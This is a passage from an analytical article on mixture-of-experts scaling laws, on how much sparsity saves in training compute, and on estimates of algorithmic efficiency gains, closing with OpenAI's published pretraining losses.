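But Clark and colleagues trained every model on 130 billion tokens and warned that the cut-off depends heavily on that number. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) also varied the number of tokens in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, training over 100 models with up to 3.7 billion total parameters on 16 to 130 billion tokens. MoE models needed longer training to become competitive, but then improved faster than dense ones. Dense models perform better when both kinds are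 badly undertrained, as very large models are on 130 billion tokens.

They also split each standard expert into many smaller ones, as in DeepSeek-V3, while keeping the number of active parameters the same. With the best split, they projected a 20-fold saving at 10²⁰ FLOP and a saving of over 40-fold at 10²⁵. The second figure extrapolates far beyond their experiments. The published layout implies that their largest MoE model had about 86 million active parameters, so it used at most 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of 10²⁵. Later studies found much smaller savings.

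### Lower loss for the same compute

*Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple and MIT, examines how to divide a fixed compute budget when both model size and sparsity can vary. The study used five budgets from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP and made between 0% and 98% of the experts inactive for each token. At every budget, the sparser models reached a lower loss. The best sparse model also had more total parameters and fewer active parameters than the best dense one. With fewer active parameters, each token takes less compute, so the same budget covers more tokens, while the extra inactive parameters add capacity with almost no extra arithmetic.

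They fitted this formula to the results, where N is the *total* parameter count, D the number of tokens and S the share of experts that are inactive:

loss = 0.94 + 16,612.5 / N^0.5962 + 5,455.67 / D^0.3954 + 0.4598 × (1 − S)^0.1666 + 17.26 / ((1 − S)^0.1603 × N^0.1595).

Take a budget of 10²⁰ FLOP. The best dense model has about 0.66 billion parameters, which leaves enough compute for 25 billion tokens. The five terms, in order, are

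0.94 + 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.46 + 0.68 = 2.59.

With 95% of the experts inactive, the best model has 5.0 billion total and 0.34 billion active parameters, and the budget covers 49 billion tokens:

0.94 + 0.03 + 0.32 + 0.28 + 0.79 = 2.36.

A dense model would need about 4.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach 2.36, according to the formula, so the saving is about fivefold. The table shows the same calculation for the other levels of sparsity. The parameter counts are the optima Abnar and colleagues report, and the other columns follow from 6ND and the formula.

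| Inactive experts | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (dense) | 0.66 billion | 0.66 billion | 25 billion | 39 | 2.59 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.1 billion | 0.62 billion | 27 billion | 44 | 2.52 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 1.8 billion | 0.55 billion | 30 billion | 56 | 2.47 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 3.2 billion | 0.45 billion | 37 billion | 81 | 2.41 | 3.3 |
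| 95% | 5.0 billion | 0.34 billion | 49 billion | 145 | 2.36 | 4.9 |
| 98% | 9.6 billion | 0.26 billion | 63 billion | 239 | 2.32 | 7 |

The bottom row is the least certain. The fit excluded the 98% models so that they could be used to test it, and its mean squared error was ten times as large on them as on the rest.

The saving grows more slowly than the ratio of total to active parameters. Going from 90% to 98% inactive experts raises that ratio about fivefold, from 7 to 36, but only doubles the saving. Each further saving therefore requires a much larger increase in memory.

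### More tokens for each active parameter

In the table, the best number of tokens per active parameter rises from 39 to 239. Two other studies also found that sparse models should train on more tokens. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) fits one law to over 280 dense and MoE models with up to 5 billion total parameters. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is based on over 300 models trained at the Chinese company Ant Group.

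The three studies disagree about how this changes with scale. For each study, the table shows how many times more tokens per active parameter the best sparse model needs than the best dense one, calculated from the published optima.

| Study and sparse design | 10²⁰ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnar and colleagues, 95% of experts inactive | 3.8 | 5.0 | Not tested |
| Tian and colleagues, 4 of 64 experts plus a shared one | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
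| Ludziejewski and colleagues, 1 of 32 experts | 6.5 | 4.0 | 2.4 |

The savings factor rises with compute in two studies and falls in the third. Their dense baselines also differ. At 10²¹ FLOP, the best dense model has about 20 tokens per parameter in the Apple study but 5 in the study by Ludziejewski and colleagues, who trained on heavily filtered educational web pages. Neither trend in the savings factor is safe to extrapolate to runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

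Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 39 tokens per active parameter, which is roughly compute-optimal for a dense model. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 400, so by the dense standard it was overtrained about tenfold. But if a sparse model needs 2.4 to 6.5 times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense one, its optimal ratio would be between 94 and 254, and DeepSeek-V3 exceeded that by a factor of only 1.6 to 4.3.

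Comparing models by active parameters alone can mislead in the same way. With 10²¹ FLOP of training compute, the best dense model in the Apple study has 2.9 billion parameters, while the best model with 95% of its experts inactive has 1.3 billion active and 21 billion total. A lab that switched from the first design to the second would report fewer than half as many active parameters, despite using the same compute and getting a better model. We would therefore expect active parameters to fall after GPT-4 if sparsity rose, even at constant compute. Rising sparsity could not easily explain the whole eightfold fall implied by Erdil's estimate for GPT-4o, though, because GPT-4 was reportedly already sparse.

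### Does the saving grow with scale?

For frontier models, how the saving changes with compute matters more than its exact size at 10²⁰ FLOP. Tian and colleagues tested this by keeping the arithmetic per token fixed and varying the total number of experts from 2 to 256, at budgets of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. They trained each model on over three times its compute-optimal number of tokens, because developers usually overtrain. The sparsest design, with 0.8% of experts active, had the lowest loss at every budget, and the saving from a given design increased with compute.

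Their law combines compute C, the share A of experts that are active, and the granularity G, which is twice the model's width divided by the width of one expert. With logarithms to base 10 for C and base 2 for G, which reproduce the published prediction, it is approximately

saving = (A + 0.0163)^(1.23 − 0.0761 log C + 0.0167 (log G)² − 0.117 log G).

For C = 10²², A = 3.1% and G = 12, the exponent is −0.65 and the saving is 0.0473^(−0.65), or about 7.2. The team tested the prediction with Ling-mini-beta, which has 17.5 billion total and 0.855 billion active parameters. Trained on the same trillion tokens as a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, it reached a slightly lower loss and did slightly better on benchmarks, using about one seventh of the compute.

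This is good evidence at around 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, the size of the test run, but extending the law further gives doubtful results. For DeepSeek-V3's design and compute, it predicts about a 12-fold saving, three times the rough upper limit from the comparison with Llama. That comparison is imprecise, but it doesn't support a saving that keeps growing.

The formula from the Apple study fails more clearly at that scale. It predicts a loss of 1.62 for DeepSeek-V3, lower than the 1.66 it predicts for a dense model with the same 671 billion parameters and the same training tokens. That is implausible, because the dense model can use all its parameters on every token. It happens because the fourth term lowers the predicted loss of sparser models by the same amount at every size, while the fifth term's penalty for sparsity shrinks as models grow. The formula is fine for comparing models with a few billion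 parameters, but not for estimating how much the inactive parameters of a frontier model reduce its loss.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the open model Kimi K2, ran its own sparsity experiments before choosing K2's design. Its 2025 technical report describes models with eight routed experts and one shared expert active per token and a varying number of experts in total. To reach a loss of 1.5, a model with 48 times as many routed experts as it uses per token needed

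- 1.69 times less compute than one with a ratio of 8
- 1.39 times less than one with a ratio of 16
- 1.15 times less than one with a ratio of 32.

Each doubling of the ratio from 8 to 32 thus cut training compute by a factor of about 1.2, compared with almost 1.5 in the Apple formula. Moonshot stopped at a ratio of 48 because sparser models would have complicated its infrastructure.

*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) covers when extra experts mainly change a scaling law's constants and leave its exponents alone. In that case, the saving stays about the same as compute grows. This also fits the Apple data, in which sparsity helped by a similar amount at all five budgets. The published experiments don't settle whether the saving stays constant, but for large runs that is a safer assumption than a saving that disappears or grows past 40.

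The sparsity ratio also leaves out design choices that affect the saving. Tian and colleagues found that experts can be too small or too large, with the best granularity around 12, and that a poorly balanced router does better with larger experts. In *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), the best share of FLOPs to spend on experts rather than attention rose with compute, though more slowly in sparser models. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compares five earlier laws and finds that none includes all five of the factors in its own law. Despite the differences between such laws, *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) describes a consensus that total parameters, active parameters or both matter most.

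### Converting a sparse model to a dense equivalent

People who compare open models often want a single number for size. A popular rule takes the geometric mean of the two parameter counts:

dense equivalent = √(total parameters × active parameters).

By the geometric-mean rule, GPT-4's leaked design is equivalent to a dense model with √(1,831 × 277), or about 710 billion, parameters, and DeepSeek-V3 to one with √(671 × 37), or about 158 billion. For a given number of training tokens, the rule implies that the compute saving equals the square root of the ratio of total to active parameters, which is a factor of 2.6 for GPT-4 and 4.3 for DeepSeek-V3.

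The origin of the geometric-mean rule is unclear. It circulates in forum posts and online calculators, usually without a derivation, and none of the scaling-law studies above proposes it. The most similar published measure is the "effective parameter count" of Clark and colleagues, which is the size of the dense model that would reach the same loss. In their law, the effective count grows as a power of the number of experts, and the exponent falls as the model gets larger, from about 0.6 at 5 million active parameters to 0.34 at 1 billion. The geometric-mean rule in effect fixes the exponent at roughly a half for models of every size.

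Still, the rule works fairly well in the few cases where we can check it. DeepSeekMoE, an early DeepSeek model, performed about as well as a dense model with 7 billion parameters, according to Tian and colleagues. The third row uses the Apple formula, and the fourth uses the estimate from DeepSeek-V3's loss on the Pile.

| MoE model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Geometric mean | Dense model of similar quality |
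|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE | 16 billion | 2.8 billion | 6.7 billion | 7 billion |
| Ling-mini-beta | 17.5 billion | 0.855 billion | 3.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| Best model at 10²⁰ FLOP with 95% of experts inactive | 5.0 billion | 0.34 billion | 1.3 billion | 1.6 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 158 billion | 150 billion |

The rule was within about 40% each time, and its largest errors made the MoE model look too small. The error was largest for Ling-mini-beta, even though both models in that comparison trained on the same data. The close agreement for DeepSeek-V3 is weaker evidence for the rule, because the 150 billion is a rough estimate.

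By this rule, GPT-4 is larger than both Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose dense equivalent is 280 billion parameters. Llama's higher active parameter count and V4 Pro's nearly equal total would each suggest a smaller difference. The rule doesn't show which model is best, because it ignores the amount and quality of the training text. The result also depends on GPT-4's active count, which is poorly supported.

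A dense equivalent that matches an MoE model's quality is also the wrong model for estimating its cost. Epoch AI explains that an MoE model is cheaper to serve than a dense model with the same total parameters and more expensive than one with the same active parameters, but that the dense model that costs the same to serve may not be the one that performs the same.

### When hardware and memory are limited

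These comparisons all ignore how quickly a cluster can perform each model's FLOP. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) took this into account in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*. At Amazon, they trained MoE models with up to 2.7 billion active and 79 billion total parameters and, like the others, found that loss kept falling as sparsity increased at a fixed number of FLOP. They then combined their scaling law with a model of how fast a real cluster can train each design, including the time spent moving tokens between experts.

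In one example, the researchers set a budget of four servers of Nvidia's B200 chips for five days. By the scaling law alone, the best design for 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP was the sparsest in the law's range, with 98.5% of parameters inactive. But above 96%, utilisation was too low for the cluster to deliver that many FLOP in five days. The best design for the cluster was less sparse, and its predicted loss was 0.031 lower than the sparsest design's on the same hardware. By the Apple formula, a dense model at around 10²¹ FLOP would need roughly 30% more compute for the same improvement. In test runs with up to 250 billion total parameters, the models' ranking changed as predicted when the researchers compared them by hardware time instead of FLOP.

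A ratio of 25 (96% sparsity) isn't a general limit, because faster links between chips would allow sparser models and slower links would favour denser ones.

Memory is also a limit, and *Can Mixture-of-Experts Surpass Dense LLMs* (2025) treats model size as a constraint alongside compute and data. A fair comparison may therefore need to hold total parameters fixed. Ludziejewski and colleagues found that MoE models often beat dense models of the same total size, even though the dense models use every parameter. Among models they trained with 1.1 billion total parameters and equal compute, those with two or four experts reached a lower loss than the dense one. The sparse models needed 36% and 61% fewer FLOP per token, so they could train on more text, and their advantage depends on having that text. The researchers' rule of thumb is that an MoE model with E experts, for E up to eight, beats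 a compute-optimal dense model of the same total size if it trains on E times as many tokens.

They also calculated the best number of experts, with one active per token, for the memory of a consumer graphics card, a single H100 and a server with eight H100s. A value of 1 means a dense model.

| Training compute (FLOP) | 24 GB | 80 GB | 640 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
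| 10²² | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10²³ | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ | 1 | 1 | 16 |

For a given amount of memory, more training compute favours a denser model. Once a model has seen plenty of text, further text helps it less, and it gains more from using a larger share of its parameters on each token. The Apple study is inconsistent on this point. According to its main text, the best sparsity for a fixed total size rises with compute, but according to its appendix, it generally falls. The study's fitted formula agrees with the appendix and with the table above. Greater sparsity always helps when memory is not limited, but a developer fitting a heavily trained model onto a small machine has good reason to choose a dense one.

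### Facts and reasoning

Sparse and dense models with the same loss may also differ in what they can do. Abnar and colleagues compared models with equal pretraining loss. Sparsity made little difference on tests of common sense, language understanding and factual knowledge, but the denser models did better on some reading comprehension tests, in which the model has to find an answer in a passage. The reason may be that they do more arithmetic per token, though the researchers say this needs further study.

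They also report an earlier result by Jelassi and colleagues (2024), who compared models by total parameters. Adding experts kept improving memorisation, but on tasks that required complex reasoning the MoE models levelled off and fell behind dense ones. The memorisation result fits the evidence from DeepSeek V4 and from Li's test of obscure facts, where total parameters mattered most for recall. A dense model with the same total uses far more arithmetic for every token, so the reasoning result doesn't mean that sparse models reason worse for the same training compute.

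Longer reasoning may close some of the gap. The Apple team gave Alibaba's Qwen1.5 models worked examples of different lengths, to make them write longer or shorter solutions to school mathematics problems. Each extra word raised accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points for the dense 1.8-billion-parameter model, 0.6 for the 4-billion one and 0.8 for an MoE model with about 2.7 billion active parameters. The test included only one MoE model, so we can't tell whether sparsity caused its larger gain. Its total size might explain the gain instead, since the dense models also gained more per word as they got larger, and the MoE model has many more total parameters than active ones.

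### The rise in sparsity among open models

Developers have followed the experiments toward sparser designs. The table uses the parameter counts that the developers published.

| Open-weight model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Sparsity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2023 | 47 billion | 13 billion | 3.6 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 2024 | 16 billion | 2.8 billion | 5.7 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 2024 | 141 billion | 39 billion | 3.6 |
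| DeepSeek-V2 | 2024 | 236 billion | 21 billion | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2025 | 400 billion | 17 billion | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 11 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 32 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 2025 | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 22 |
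| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2026 | 552 billion | 16 billion | 35 |

The highest ratio rose about tenfold in three years, mostly before the end of 2025. *MoE Model Sparsity*, an interactive chart of open models, shows the same trend whether sparsity is measured by parameters, as in the table, or by experts. The two measures can differ a lot. DeepSeek-V3 uses 5.5% of its parameters for each token but only 3.5% of its experts, because attention and other shared parts always run. Moonshot's figure of 48 for Kimi K2 is based on routed experts, while the table's ratio of 32 is based on parameters.

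GPT-4 already had a sparsity ratio of 6.6 if the leak is right, so only the increase since then can have made later models more efficient than GPT-4. Three rough calculations give similar answers:

- By the geometric-mean rule, going from 6.6 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 saves a factor of √(33 / 6.6), or 2.2.
- In the Apple formula, going from a ratio of 7 to 36 saves a factor of 2.1.
- GPT-4 reportedly used 2 of 16 experts, a ratio of 8 by Moonshot's measure. Going from there to Kimi K2's 48 saves a factor of 1.7.

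Greater sparsity since GPT-4 has therefore had about the same effect as doubling training compute. That is much less than the fivefold annual growth in compute for the largest runs before 2025. Any efficiency gain larger than a doubling must have come mainly from better data and training methods.

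## Did gains in training efficiency amount to a hidden scale-up?

If sparser designs, better data and better training methods made each FLOP more productive in 2025 than in 2022, a 2025 run with GPT-4's FLOP count would have been equivalent to a larger run in 2022. Forecasters often combine such efficiency gains with hardware and spending trends in a single growth rate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies a 1.5-fold yearly gain in computing power per dollar by a 2.5-fold yearly rise in spending and by the yearly gain in efficiency, for a total of about tenfold. The first two factors multiply to 3.75, so the efficiency gain must be about 2.7-fold. On this view, pretraining could have kept growing in the sense that matters for forecasts even while FLOP counts stayed flat.

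### Defining effective compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the gain by comparing an old training method with a new one. A method here includes the architecture, the optimiser and the split between parameters and tokens. For a given loss,

efficiency gain = compute the old method needs / compute the new method needs

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain.

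Suppose a new method reaches a given loss with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the old method would need 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach the same loss. The new method is three times as efficient, and the new run's effective compute is 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The measured gain in efficiency depends on which older method we compare against, and it can also depend on the loss we want to reach. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, the main type of language model before 2017. To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach 4.4, which takes a larger run, it needed 29 times as much.

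### Estimates from existing models

The most cited estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that had known losses on Wikipedia articles or another standard set of English text. They then adapted the DeepMind scaling formula so that parameters and tokens become more valuable each year:

effective parameters = N × e^(a × years since the reference date)

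effective tokens = D × e^(b × years since the reference date).

The best-fitting values of a and b imply that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency per year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range of 2 to 6.

Developers adopted better methods and ran larger training runs at the same time, so the fit can't easily separate their effects. It also can't distinguish better text from better use of the same text. Over nine years, the fitted rate compounds to a 22,000-fold gain, but no comparison in the data shows a gain close to that. Anson Ho, the study's joint first author, writes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the formula assumes all labs are equally efficient at any given time. A critic has argued that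 without this assumption, the growth rate could be up to nine times lower.

Newer estimates of efficiency gains use benchmark scores instead of loss, and they are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models that had taken different tests on one scale. Its main method gives a gain of about sixfold per year, and two alternative methods give tenfold and twentyfold.

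Scher (2025), in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, looked at models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given score with less training compute than any earlier model. For each score, Scher fitted a line to the decline in compute over time. The median line implies a 16-fold efficiency gain per year and a weighted average implies nearly 60-fold, but the individual lines range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. A commenter suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were responsible for the result. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell to 44-fold.

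Short gaps between releases explain some of the extreme values. Anson Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

Anson Ho's own best guess is that training efficiency, including post-training, improves tenfold per year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. Ho finds this puzzling. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold per year would make DeepSeek's methods about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs don't look that different.

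*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the price of running a model to reach a fixed score on a science test fell 3.2-fold a year, using open models and adjusting for cheaper hardware. It treats the similarity to the 2.7-fold training estimate as agreement. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks the match is a coincidence and that the price fell mainly because developers distilled ever better large models into small ones. If so, the fall in price is poor evidence about how efficiently anyone trains a frontier model.

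### Estimates from experiments

Gundlach and colleagues trained small models and changed one feature at a time, such as the optimiser or the way the model encodes word order. Most changes reduced the training compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 they got by multiplying the separate savings. They then included estimates from other work for MoE designs (2), better data (3) and better tokenizers (1.6), which brought the total to about 76, still far below 22,000.

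They attribute most of the gap to the transformer's advantage growing with compute. They extrapolate to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute of notable models in 2023, and estimate that switching to transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. Moving from Kaplan and colleagues' split between parameters and tokens to DeepMind's reduces it by another factor of 3.7, and all other changes by 2.6. The combined factor is about 3,360, or 2.1 per year. The first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. But the largest models in these scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of compute.

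An experiment published in September 2026 separated the effect of data from that of the model. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers took one openly published training recipe and one public text collection, then trained models on different combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than loss, which would have been an unfair measure because the training texts differed. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the oldest text to the newest helped as much as using 12.0 times the compute, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute. Together, the two changes improved efficiency about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold per year, which is well below the 44-fold gain obtained by multiplying the separate effects.

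Byrnes arrives at a similar rate by another route. Karpathy's nanochat program can train a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes roughly divides this 600-fold saving into

- 6 for cheaper hardware
- 5 for better learning algorithms
- 2.5 for engineering that makes the same arithmetic run faster
- 8 for better data.

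Only the algorithms and the data reduce the FLOP required. Together they save a factor of 40 over seven years, or 1.7-fold per year.

Much larger gains are possible at larger scales. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a recipe that matches the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute. The recipe uses around 2 × 10²³ FLOP, some 20,000 times as much as the largest run in the September experiment. Magic's result also shows how much efficiency can differ between developers in the same year. It doesn't measure the gain since GPT-4, because the comparison is with a 2026 model. It also came too late to affect the models of 2025.

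### What would a doubling of FLOP be worth?

Suppose a lab doubles its training compute between August 2022, when OpenAI reportedly finished training GPT-4, and August 2025. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o. The table multiplies that twofold increase by each of five estimates of the efficiency gain. The lowest comes from Byrnes, who counts only core algorithms and puts their gain since 2018 at under tenfold, excluding the transformer itself.

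| Basis | Gain per year | Gain over three years | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, core algorithms only | 1.3 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| September 2026 experiment, data and recipes | 1.57 | 3.9 | 7.7 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), loss | 2.7 | 19.5 | 39 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), benchmarks | 6 | 216 | 432 |
| Anson Ho's best guess, with post-training | 10 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The same doubling could mean anything from 4-fold to 2,000-fold growth in effective compute, depending on the assumed yearly rate of efficiency gains. Even the original 95% interval from the 2024 study gives a range of 11-fold to 512-fold. Small differences in the yearly rate compound into very large ones over three years, so a claim about effective compute is hard to interpret without the rate it assumes.

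Efficiency also improved before GPT-4, so we can't count the gains only in the years after it. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, training compute grew about 4.5-fold per year. If efficiency improved 2.7-fold per year, effective compute grew about 12-fold per year. If training compute then only doubled over three years, it grew 1.26-fold per year, and the same efficiency gains would bring effective compute growth to 3.4-fold per year. In this example, effective compute kept growing, but much more slowly than before.

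To keep up the earlier pace, efficiency would have had to improve about 9.6-fold per year after GPT-4. Anson Ho's best guess is close to that, but the match does not establish that better methods fully replaced the missing FLOP, because the rate before GPT-4 is based on loss, while the rate after it is based mostly on benchmarks and includes post-training. Redwood Research suggested in May 2025 that efficiency had recently improved by somewhat less than threefold per year when measured by loss, and by about 4.5-fold on practical tasks. Either figure would mean a partial hidden scale-up, which has much better support than a full one.

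### Which gains count after GPT-4?

The historical rate may be too high even for a partial scale-up, because much of it comes from changes that OpenAI had already made by GPT-4. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the problem with a series of MoE transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by 63% per year, but they stay twice as efficient as dense transformers throughout.

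GPT-4 was already a transformer and, by the leaked figures, had enough training tokens, so the two changes behind 88% of Gundlach and colleagues' total efficiency gain add almost nothing to a comparison with GPT-4. To continue the old trend, developers needed new improvements of similar size. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats gains that grow with compute as weak evidence against extrapolating past progress. Such gains also can't explain much improvement in models whose training compute hardly grew. Anson Ho thinks better data is more likely to explain recent progress made with little extra compute.

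It is unclear how well gains from data carry over to frontier models. The paper on the September 2026 experiment points out that a small model has little capacity, so the choice of text matters a lot, while a large one can train on mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a large run would have to repeat many times. On the other hand, the experiment left out synthetic data and text written by paid experts, which could have helped the leading labs more than better filtering did.

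They also argue that savings in FLOP understate what model research achieved, because MoE designs, more stable training and faster attention mattered mainly by making larger runs possible. But a lab's FLOP count already includes the extra compute in those larger runs, so counting it again as an efficiency gain would exaggerate growth.

Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure of a fourfold yearly improvement includes some double counting of this kind. Suppose a lab buys more chips, its utilisation drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. The engineers might reasonably call this a 1.5-fold gain, but an outsider who multiplied that gain by the growth in the lab's FLOP would count it twice.

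Post-training also complicates the benchmark-based estimates. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points per year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) compares open reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well. Their scores on the index rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Around half of the recent progress in open models may therefore not have required base models that predict text better. Many reasoning models also generate far more tokens per answer, so the extra compute needed to run them offsets part of the apparent saving in training compute.

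*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against a large general gain in training efficiency. It uses thousands of model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest benchmark scores that developers could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, limits fitted to earlier models also held for later ones, with an error below 2%. In mathematics, the limit kept rising. If each FLOP had become six or ten times more effective every year, we would expect most of these limits to move. However, typical models could still have become more efficient by catching up with the best, and the limit has little room to rise on benchmarks where many models already score near the maximum.

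### A better model or a cheaper one

A lab can use an efficiency gain to train a better model with the same compute or an equally good model with less. Suppose a lab used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run, and its methods then become ten times more efficient. If it uses the same amount again, its effective compute rises to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If it cuts the run to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, its effective compute stays at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and there is no hidden scale-up.

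OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU. From such comparisons, Anson Ho calculates that training efficiency improves 2- to 5-fold per year. DeepSeek-V3 used efficiency gains both to improve performance and to reduce compute. It is probably a better model than GPT-4 and took about 15% of the compute.

Scher's 16- to 60-fold rates measure how quickly developers reduce the training compute needed to match a capability level that someone else has already reached. Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier because followers can learn from the leading model's output. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the original BERT's performance with 3% of the training compute. The leading lab has no better model to learn from, so multiplying a frontier run's compute by Scher's rates would overstate its effective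 compute.

A lab may also discover better methods well before it uses them in a released model. gw suggests this happened at OpenAI, citing Brockman's description of Spud as two years of research coming together. If so, OpenAI's 2024 and 2025 models used only some of the efficiency gains its researchers had already found.

To find out how a lab used its efficiency gains, we would need the training FLOP of its successive base models and their losses on the same text. The lab used the gains to train better models if loss fell while FLOP stayed level, and to save money if FLOP fell while loss stayed level. Benchmark scores can't settle this because they also reflect the effects of post-training.

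The differences in loss would be small. For a model with GPT-4's leaked active parameters and training tokens, the DeepMind formula predicts that doubling compute would lower the loss by about 0.014, a 39-fold increase in effective compute by about 0.06, and a 2,000-fold increase by less than 0.10. These values apply only to the text and tokenizer used to fit the formula, and the differences could be larger or smaller on other text.

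## What do the labs' published pretraining losses show?

In November 2026, Pachocki released the pretraining losses of 13 OpenAI base models, all measured on the same held-out text (text the models did not see in training). To see how OpenAI used its efficiency gains, we would also need the models' training compute, but the chart only plots loss against release date. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would help competitors, but wants developers to base shared safety standards on this measure.

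### OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5

The test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase, and OpenAI relied on this test long before it published the chart. When its researchers discussed GPT-4.5, they called the codebase their best held-out text because they knew it was not on the internet. According to the notes in *GPT 4.5*, they joked that a model "is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code).

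The table gives the figures that overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) quotes from the release. The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the correct next token.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| A later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
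| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines. The loss falls by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. They left out an unreleased internal model, so the steeper line doesn't depend on it. The ratio varies with how the lines are fitted, and METR puts it between 4 and 10, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

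Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead. In those laws, each doubling of compute removes a fixed fraction of the loss above a floor, so steady growth in compute brings smaller and smaller improvements.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2

The slower line averages a large early drop with a long flat stretch. It falls by 0.07 to 0.09 in total between GPT-3.5 and February 2026, depending on when in 2022 we date GPT-3.5. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08, which leaves almost no improvement for the nearly three years after GPT-4.

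Mowshowitz also sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 in the chart. The exception is GPT-4.5, which was a larger model. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, and that its base models began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

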